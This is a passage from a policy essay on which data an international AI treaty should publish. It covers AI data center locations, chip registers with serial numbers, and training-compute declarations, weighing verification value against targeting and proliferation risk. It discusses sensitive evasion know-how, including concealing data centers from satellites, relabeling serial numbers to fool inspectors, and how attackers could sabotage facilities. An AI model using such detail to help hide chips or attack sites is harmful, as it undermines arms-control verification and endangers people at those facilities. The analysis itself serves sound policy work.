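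States outside the exchange have more to gain from public declarations, especially if they have no spy satellites. Kristensen argued this in 2011, when it looked as if the New START data might stay secret. Many people hoped the treaty would lead to talks with other nuclear powers, and he warned that secrecy could create mistrust and make those powers less willing to join. He wanted the United States and Russia to publish at least their totals for each type of weapon, and to keep releasing the fuller unclassified version of the data that had been available under START.

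Other critics of the secrecy stressed accountability at home. Governments normally classify information to keep it from an adversary, but under a treaty the adversary already receives the declaration. If Washington classified its own declaration, it would be keeping the data from American citizens, not from Moscow. This argument is strong when the treaty partner is the only serious threat, but weaker for AI, because criminals and states outside the treaty might also want to rob or sabotage a data center.

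Defenders of secrecy replied that security comes from what the two governments know about each other. A government decides whether to build more weapons partly from its rival's declarations and can send inspectors if it has doubts, while a private citizen with the same file can do neither. On this view, voters need to know the overall policy and the totals, and elected representatives with access to secrets can oversee the rest, as they do with the classified part of a defense budget. START lends this some support. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts thought the treaty's greatest benefit was the understanding the two governments gained by working together for 15 years. Most of that work took place out of public view.

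The argument from mutual knowledge suits a treaty in which the two parties hold nearly all the weapons. It suits AI less well, because other countries could catch up with the leaders within a few years. Their governments would have to decide whether to hold back too, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues they would see much less than the United States and China would. Publication, or at least wider access to the confidential tier, would give them better evidence than the leaders' word.

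It is hard to establish whether published data makes the public trust a treaty more. Kristensen's warning about mistrust was a prediction, and he cited no surveys or experiments. The Congressional Research Service notes that a treaty's contribution to confidence is harder to measure than compliance, though it means confidence between governments. A survey experiment could test the effect on the public by showing some people a treaty's published figures and others only an official assurance that both sides were complying.

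Published figures may also make people more worried. After the unexplained rise in Russian warheads in September 2011, Kristensen concluded that the treaty was already increasing uncertainty about the two countries' forces. He blamed the lack of detail in the published totals. A breakdown by missile type might well have explained the rise.

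## Should the locations of AI data centers be public?

START and New START kept geographic coordinates confidential, although each government had photographed the other's missile bases from orbit for decades. An AI treaty with the same rule would withhold locations that anyone can look up. Companies announce their largest data centers to investors, local governments publish the permits, and commercial satellite firms sell images of the sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the coordinates of more than a dozen named data centers, in countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, to a hundredth of a second of arc (about 30 centimeters of latitude).

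Smaller data centers are much less exposed, however, and a declaration could give away more than an address.

### What outsiders can already find out

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, runs the most detailed public tracker of AI data centers. The tracker started in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Data centers* now covers 96 sites around the world, including Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 megawatts (MW) and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. As of December 3, 2026, the tracker covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

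The researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company statements or permits, and look for it in satellite images. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the chips use, because nearly all of that power becomes heat. At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and estimated from the size of the fans that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. The researchers then use the power to estimate how many chips the building holds.

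About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is usually between 70 and 140 MW. The method occasionally fails badly. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. The tracker also misses many sites below 100 MW, and often cannot identify which company is using the chips at the sites it finds.

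Tracking works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. It estimates when individual buildings opened partly from the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and by August 2026 it put the site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could not keep this site secret by classifying its address. But most of the sites in Epoch's tracker are American, and local governments elsewhere do not always put permits online. A complete public list would therefore probably add more to what is publicly known about China's data centers than about American ones.

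### How detectability falls with size

Scher and colleagues estimate that finding a data center ranges from easy at 100,000 H100-equivalents to quite difficult below 100. Smaller sites are harder to find because they have fewer visible signs, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling towers or large chillers would look out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image-recognition program that found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that level.

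Smaller sites can still break a treaty. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which their draft bans training:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | A large complex with its own substation |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling equipment |
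| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A cluster of 1,000 could thus complete a banned run in less than two weeks in a building that satellites might never pick out.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could perhaps conceal a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Its electricity use would not necessarily expose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100 chips, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter, since a smelter draws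 enough power to disguise a data center. But the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, enough for 30 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

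The value of a declared location depends on the size of the site. A rival government would learn almost nothing new from the address of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the declaration still matters because it commits the state to a complete list and gives inspectors a place to enter. The rival could probably find a site with 10,000 on its own, but the declaration saves it the work of picking that site out from hundreds of other data centers, as well as cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock. For sites with 1,000 or fewer, the declaration may be the only reliable evidence of where the chips are.

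Publishing locations would also add the most risk at small sites. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 100 H100 chips cost about $3 million, and a startup or university that owns them may not have much security. A public list of these sites would help thieves, and the public could do little to check it.

Military and classified sites need separate treatment at any size. A satellite may show a large building with chillers on an army base, but there is no permit or press release to explain what is inside. A declaration would therefore reveal more to the other parties than one for a commercial site of the same size, and the military would have more reason to withhold it. One compromise would be to declare the base and the size of the cluster confidentially, without identifying the building, and escort inspectors to it. This would make it harder for inspectors to check the declaration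 against satellite images before they arrived.

### Who might attack a data center, and what would they need to know?

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon said that two sites in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power. About 60 cloud services in the region went down or ran poorly (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and there were outages in banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider (Tom's Hardware,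 *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Iran said it had targeted Amazon deliberately.

The strikes show that a commercial data center can become a target in a war, but secrecy might not have protected these three, because a state with long-range drones can find a large commercial building without a treaty list.

A public list would help some attackers more than others. A rival government inside the treaty would already have the addresses from the confidential tier, and probably from its own satellites. A hostile state outside the treaty could find the largest sites in public trackers, but might learn of medium-sized ones from the list. Terrorists and criminals have the fewest means of searching, so they would learn the most, though they could do less damage than states could.

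Sabotage requires finer detail than a missile strike. Someone who wants to stop a data center without destroying it needs to know which substation feeds it, how the cooling works and where the network cables run. Some of this is already public. In 2024 the Memphis utility published a marked-up satellite image of xAI's first Colossus site, showing two substations and their capacities of 8 and 150 MW. But a full engineering diagram might also show buried cables and which backup system would fail first, neither of which is visible in a photograph.

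Hackers, by contrast, may not need an address. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. Several researchers said that security at leading AI companies had improved but was "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks," according to the study as quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state agencies with 1,000 or more staff that could attack a company's network, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware at the same time. Keeping locations secret would hardly hinder most of this, although knowing where technicians work does help recruiters.

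### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want rivals to be able to attack each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. A government that expected this would have less reason to seek dominance. The paper also advises building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people.

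For such a threat to work, rivals must know where the important data centers are, so the proposal supports declaring their locations but not publishing them, since the governments making the threats have satellites and could share addresses confidentially. Locations alone would not be enough, because the threat is aimed at a particular project and even Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site. A government that knew only the addresses might attack a data center serving ordinary customers.

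The proposal also gives states a reason to leave sites off the register. Scher and colleagues want chips in a limited number of declared facilities, partly because these are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A state that sees the register as a target list may keep a reserve of chips elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend moving data centers away from cities. Scher and colleagues do not, partly because they think it should be possible to shut down a data center without much collateral damage. The outages in March suggest that this is too optimistic for a site that also handles payments. Moving such a site away from a city would protect people from an explosion, but they would still lose the payment service.

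### What publication offers in return

People who live near a data center have their own reasons to know about it. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12, according to the Federation of American Scientists. To identify the excess, residents and campaigners needed to know only where the site was and what the permit allowed.

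Outsiders can catch false claims in the same way. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the same kind of check could help a treaty. If governments published a list of their large sites, anyone who found an unlisted one would have grounds to ask for an explanation. The list would also save analysts much of the work of finding the declared sites, because satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for searching a whole country.

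Publishing locations would also benefit neighboring countries. The 473 MW DayOne site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is near the border with Singapore, which has an interest in knowing about a possible military target there.

Publication might also help protect a data center in wartime. Under the law of war, an attacker may not target a civilian building unless it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker cannot easily claim ignorance if a government has publicly declared the site civilian. But declaring a site civilian does not make it so, and a data center that serves both banks and an army may lose its protection. The drafters have not settled what status to recommend. The commentary by Scher and colleagues suggests that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities, while a version on the website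 of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that other treaties might forbid this.

States can also promise not to attack each other's sites while keeping the locations confidential. Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged confidential lists of their nuclear facilities under an agreement not to attack them. Such a promise binds only the countries that make it, so it would not have stopped a state outside the agreement from sending drones.

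### How much detail should be public?

A government can disclose a location at several levels of detail. For a commercial data center, publishing each level would have roughly these effects:

| Detail | Verification value | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Very low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Region | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Named site and town | High for large sites | High for large sites | Low for large sites, higher for small ones | Low |
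| Exact coordinates | Slightly higher than for a named site | Little more | Low for visible sites, high for obscure ones | Low |
| Site diagram | Low for the public, high for inspectors | Low | High | Low to moderate |
| Position of power, cooling and network links | Low for the public, high for inspectors | Low | Very high | Low to moderate |

Publishing data center locations carries a fairly low proliferation risk at any level of detail because an address does not help anyone build a model. However, detailed plans could show another country how to lay out a large cluster, and the address of a small site could help someone steal chips.

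The ratings support a public list of large commercial sites by name and town. The cutoff could be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, since most of the sites that open-source trackers find are in that range and a public list would add little risk. Exact coordinates could stay confidential without the public losing much, because anyone who knows a large site's name and town can usually find it. Smaller sites and military sites would also be confidential. Inspectors need to see the power, cooling and network links, but they could study the diagrams at the site, so no central database would hold plans of every data center covered by the treaty.

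The cutoff would need regular review. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so with a fixed cutoff, a list that began with only the largest sites would soon include many ordinary commercial ones.

Negotiators would also have to word the secrecy rule carefully. A clause like New START's, which covered even a party's own site diagrams, could conflict with local laws that require companies to publish plans before they build. START's narrower rule would not interfere with local permitting.

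## Should chip inventories be public?

Inspectors need to know a building's address and what should be inside it. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for five facts about the chips in every registered cluster: their location, type, quantity, serial numbers ("or other unique identifiers where available") and interconnects (the links that let chips work together).

| Field | What an inspector could do with it | What an outsider would gain |
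|---|---|---|
| Location | Visit the cluster | A place to rob or attack |
| Type | Convert a number of chips into computing power | Knowledge of which sites hold the chips that resell best |
| Quantity | Count the chips and compare them with the site's power use | The size of the stock at each site |
| Serial number | Check each chip against the list and follow it between sites | Genuine numbers to copy onto other equipment |
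| Interconnects | Judge whether the chips could train one large model together | Part of the design of a working cluster |

A chip count means little without the chip type. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the roughly 80,000 chips in one American smuggling case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, because about half of them were newer, faster B200s. Interconnects also matter, because a thousand chips with slow links can serve customers but would struggle to train one large model. However, publishing interconnect details, like publishing detailed site plans, could help another country design a cluster, so this field has the clearest proliferation risk.

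### Why the draft draws its line at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because of how long an unregistered set of that size would need for a forbidden training run. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. To reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's duty to report training begins, they would need

10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds

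or a little over seven days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the ban begins, would take a hundred times as long, about two years. The owner of an unregistered set could therefore skip the reporting duty fairly easily but would find it impractical to break the ban. Scher and colleagues say the line might have to fall to 8 chips, which would double both times. They did not go lower at the start because small sets are hard to find and because they wanted to leave hobbyists alone.

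Small clusters are difficult to register even when nobody is hiding them. A million chips would fill 100 entries in clusters of 10,000 but 50,000 entries in clusters of 20, many of them from universities and startups that have never dealt with an arms control treaty. To find these clusters, a government would have to pass a law requiring owners to report them, search distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centers. For clusters below the size threshold, the draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to detect new clusters assembled from loose chips.

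### What serial numbers are for

With a list of serial numbers, inspectors can pick fifty at random and ask to see those chips, or read the numbers in a rack they choose and look them up. When chips move, their numbers should disappear from one site's entry and appear in another's. Serial numbers also prevent a state from getting the same 5,000 chips counted twice by moving them to a second hall overnight.

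Serial numbers can identify chips only if each number stays with its chip, and smugglers have already found a way around that. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen quoted an investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other equipment. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have since accused three employees of the server maker Super Micro of helping to send $2.5 billion of servers to China and using fake equipment to mislead a US inspector. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the records of five American prosecutions also mention relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

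An electronic identity is harder to copy than a label. Some recent chips hold a secret key, so an inspector can send one of them a random number and check that it returns the correct signature. Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common, but they see severe problems in relying on them against a state, because the state might not trust the chip's supplier or might break the protection on its own chips. Inspectors would probably want to open some servers as well.

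START and New START also gave missiles unique identifiers, which stayed confidential. Publishing them would have done little to aid detection, since the public would not come across missiles for sale. Chips, however, have a resale market. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, many with photographs. If the register were public, anyone who could read a serial number in such a photograph could look up where the chip was supposed to be.

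That benefit would probably not last, because sellers would cover the serial numbers. The harm would last longer, because a public register would give smugglers millions of plausible numbers to show inspectors. Publishing the whole list would therefore mainly help smugglers. It would be safer to let customs officers and police look up individual numbers, and to publish only the numbers of missing chips. Forgers would have no use for numbers listed as missing, and honest buyers of second-hand chips could check the list before paying.

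### How to find missing chips by arithmetic

Suppose a state's register lists 1,000,000 chips at the start of a year. Over the year it reports acquiring 300,000 and destroying 20,000. The register at the end of the year should list

1,000,000 + 300,000 − 20,000 = 1,280,000

chips. If the state declares only 1,265,000, then 15,000 are unexplained. That is just 1.2 percent of the stock, but 15,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

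The missing 15,000 chips may have an innocent explanation. Some may be in transit, or may have broken and been thrown away. Others may have gone abroad or to small owners below the 16-chip line, and so left the register legally. The draft is meant to ensure that each of these is documented. States must announce transfers in advance, and a broken chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction, so a state could not account for the missing chips just by saying they had burned out.

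Totals alone would show inspectors that 15,000 chips are missing but not which ones. With serial numbers, they can compare the old list, the new list and the year's documents to identify each missing chip and its last declared site. If 14,000 of them were last declared at the same data center, inspectors can start there.

A dishonest state can also hide chips without creating a gap in the register. If it acquires 315,000 chips, reports 300,000 and hides the rest, the register will show 1,280,000 and no gap. To catch this, inspectors need a figure for acquisitions that does not come from the state. Producers' sales data can supply one because the industry is so concentrated. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors in them. If their records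 show 315,000 chips going to the country, inspectors can see that 15,000 are missing from its declaration. They can check the opening figure against past sales in the same way, which matters because a chip hidden before the first declaration never enters the balance.

Sales data has two large gaps, however. First, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, explains that Nvidia often does not sell to the final user, and that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The producer's records show the first buyer, who may be in another country. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out how hard it is to account for millions of individual chips at every stage of the supply chain. Second, foreign sales records do not cover chips that a Chinese company makes for Chinese customers, so Beijing would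 be supplying both the declaration and the evidence for it. Article VI of the draft would therefore put monitoring in the chip factories and follow new chips from fabrication to installation.

Journalists have already attempted this kind of balance for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Trade statistics show a similar mismatch. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain this, though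 the two customs services may also classify goods differently.

Most of the documents behind the balance would have to be confidential. Serial numbers would help forgers, and a count for each small site would help thieves. Transfer notices are probably the most dangerous to publish while they are current, because they would describe a shipment two weeks before it left. At the 2025 price, a shipment of 1,000 H100 chips is worth about $31 million. The totals for the year (chips at the start, acquired, destroyed and at the end) carry much less risk. Governments could hold them back for a few months, as the parties to START did with most notifications, so that inspectors could look into a gap before it became public.

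### Chip tracking in late 2026

Chip tracking today is mostly a by-product of American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reports are made. The exporter or other party transferring the chips makes the reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19.

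The same rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries. The threshold equals about 758 H100 chips, 47 times the draft treaty's threshold. Malaysia is considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of high-end chips, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

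These measures give Washington information about exports, but they are not a register of all chips because they omit those that stay in the United States and those that China makes itself. They also do not show where a chip goes after delivery. American authorities have resorted to hiding tracking devices in shipments that looked suspicious, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

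Congress is considering a more systematic approach in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking their location. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement, and would permit "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one such mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. In November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip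 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The leading technical option for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared this method with physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and network-based methods. Tavenner reports that only the timed signal and physical inspection met all their criteria, and that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed signal. GeoComply's *Location verification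 for export controls* shows that companies have begun to sell location checks for chips.

A timed signal can show which region a chip is in but not which building, and it cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected. It is therefore more useful alongside a register of where each chip ought to be, a combination that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends. Even a correct location may not show whom the chip serves. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

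Estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to reveal a gap of 15,000 chips, which shows how little outsiders can establish without a register. The US Justice Department brings individual cases, including one against a Californian company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Epoch AI adds up known cases and press reports to get almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then allows for undetected smuggling, and separately estimates sales by dealers inside China. The combined median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that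 is detected, which Epoch AI puts at between 10 and 80 percent.

If these estimates are roughly right, an honest Chinese register would contain several hundred thousand smuggled chips. Including serial numbers would give Beijing even more reason to avoid a detailed register, because American investigators could use them to trace the chips to their first buyers and shut down the networks that supplied them. But the draft also accepts "other unique identifiers", so inspectors could attach new treaty tags to the chips China already has and leave the manufacturers' numbers out of the register. Inspectors could not then match those chips to individual sales, but they could still track each chip from the day it was tagged.

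### Nothing, national counts or counts by site?

Governments could publish nothing from the register, a national count for each type of chip, or a count for each site.

| What is public | Verification value | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Very low | None | None |
| National counts by chip type | Moderate | Moderate | Very low | Low |
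| Counts by site | Moderate for large sites, low for small ones | High for large sites | Low for large sites, high for small ones | Low to moderate |

If governments published nothing, inspectors would still have the full register, but independent analysts and governments outside the exchange would have no declared figure to check.

If countries published national chip counts by type, analysts could compare a declared figure, such as 400,000 H100s, with estimates of Nvidia's sales and with customs data, and might detect a large understatement. The counts would not reveal the chips' locations to thieves or saboteurs.

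Publishing chip counts by site would let the public check declarations for large sites more directly. For example, a declaration of 50,000 chips at a building with cooling for 150,000 would attract attention. Publishing the counts or addresses of small sites would mainly help thieves. Governments could therefore publish rounded counts for the very large sites whose names and towns are already public, and keep the rest confidential.

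National counts by chip type look like the best starting point, but listing chips by product name would create two problems. If China listed a chip that the United States has never allowed into China, it would be publicly admitting to smuggling. And if one company owned nearly all of a country's chips of one type, the national count would reveal that company's stock. Grouping chips into a few performance classes would ease both problems, but analysts could then no longer compare the counts with sales of individual products.

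## Should the compute used in training runs be public?

A chip register shows how much computing a country could do, and a training declaration shows how much of it went into a particular model. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would need approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen unregistered H100 chips would take about two years to reach the higher threshold.

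Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training begins. Compute is the best available proxy because of scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers add data, compute and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

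Compute is also easier to check than most facts about a model, because the chips registered at each site limit how much compute it could have used. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous model". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The parties would still have to agree on how to count. Developers train a model in two main stages, and the draft counts both. In pretraining the model learns to predict text, and in post-training developers adapt it to particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The draft would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general limit, mainly to stop large modifications of the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Chips can also calculate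 faster at lower precision. To keep developers from shrinking a declared total by changing the number format, the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### What outsiders can work out from one figure

The compute used in a run depends on four things:

compute = chips × speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 percent utilization, the time is

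10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. Anyone who knows the compute and the dates can turn the formula around to get the size of the cluster. If the same run had taken 60 days, it would have needed about 48,000 chips. The reader has to guess the utilization, but a range of 30 to 50 percent still gives 39,000 to 64,000.

Outsiders may not even need a run's dates to estimate its chip count from its compute. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasting that long would need between 24,000 and 32,000 H100s. The number format adds some uncertainty, because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

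A second formula links compute to the model and its data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, or short piece of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a government published that a model known to have a trillion parameters took 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) to train, readers could infer that the developer had trained it on about 17 trillion tokens.

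The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test both formulas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the second formula gives about 13.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion. Pretraining took about 54 days, so the first formula, with the same speed and utilization as before, gives about 1,600 chips, and DeepSeek used 2,048. But a reader who put the model's total of 671 billion parameters into the second formula would get less than a trillion tokens.

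A reader who knows only the compute can still estimate the model's size by assuming a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. With 60 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP implies

√(10²⁶ / (6 × 60)) ≈ 5.3 × 10¹¹

or about 530 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter the answer would be about 910 billion, and at 120 about 370 billion.

Outsiders made this kind of inference in December 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong reply to the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov cut the number of parameters in use from 650 billion to 450 billion, and the cluster from the equivalent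 of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. At Nesov's assumed 60 tokens per parameter, the second formula gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit McCandlish disclosed.

Anthropic has not confirmed these guesses. But the ceiling was informative because it was below the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Nesov had previously assumed, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁷ would not have changed that estimate. Nesov also noticed that the word "most" allowed for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. A treaty declaration would have to cover each model separately to avoid this ambiguity.

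### Does the scale of a run help imitators?

From a compute figure, a rival could learn roughly how many chips to buy but not what to run on them. Baker and colleagues count code and data among the information that most needs protection during verification, so publishing the draft's full training report would be far more dangerous than publishing its compute estimate.

Stolen methods are also less useful to a rival with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help mainly in large runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An imitator would need both the technique and the chips, and publishing a compute figure would not provide either one.

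A training run's compute reveals more when the model's capability is also known. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other with 8 × 10²⁵. The second company's methods are almost four times as efficient, so spies would know which company to target. A government considering cheating would also learn that a smaller hidden cluster could be enough to train such a model.

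Anthropic's statement raised this last concern. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would have governments make advances in training methods public, because they would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough too. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, training a model of that level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 100 times the threshold for the draft's ban, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half its top 8-bit speed would need almost four months to do it.

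### How the European Union divides the same information

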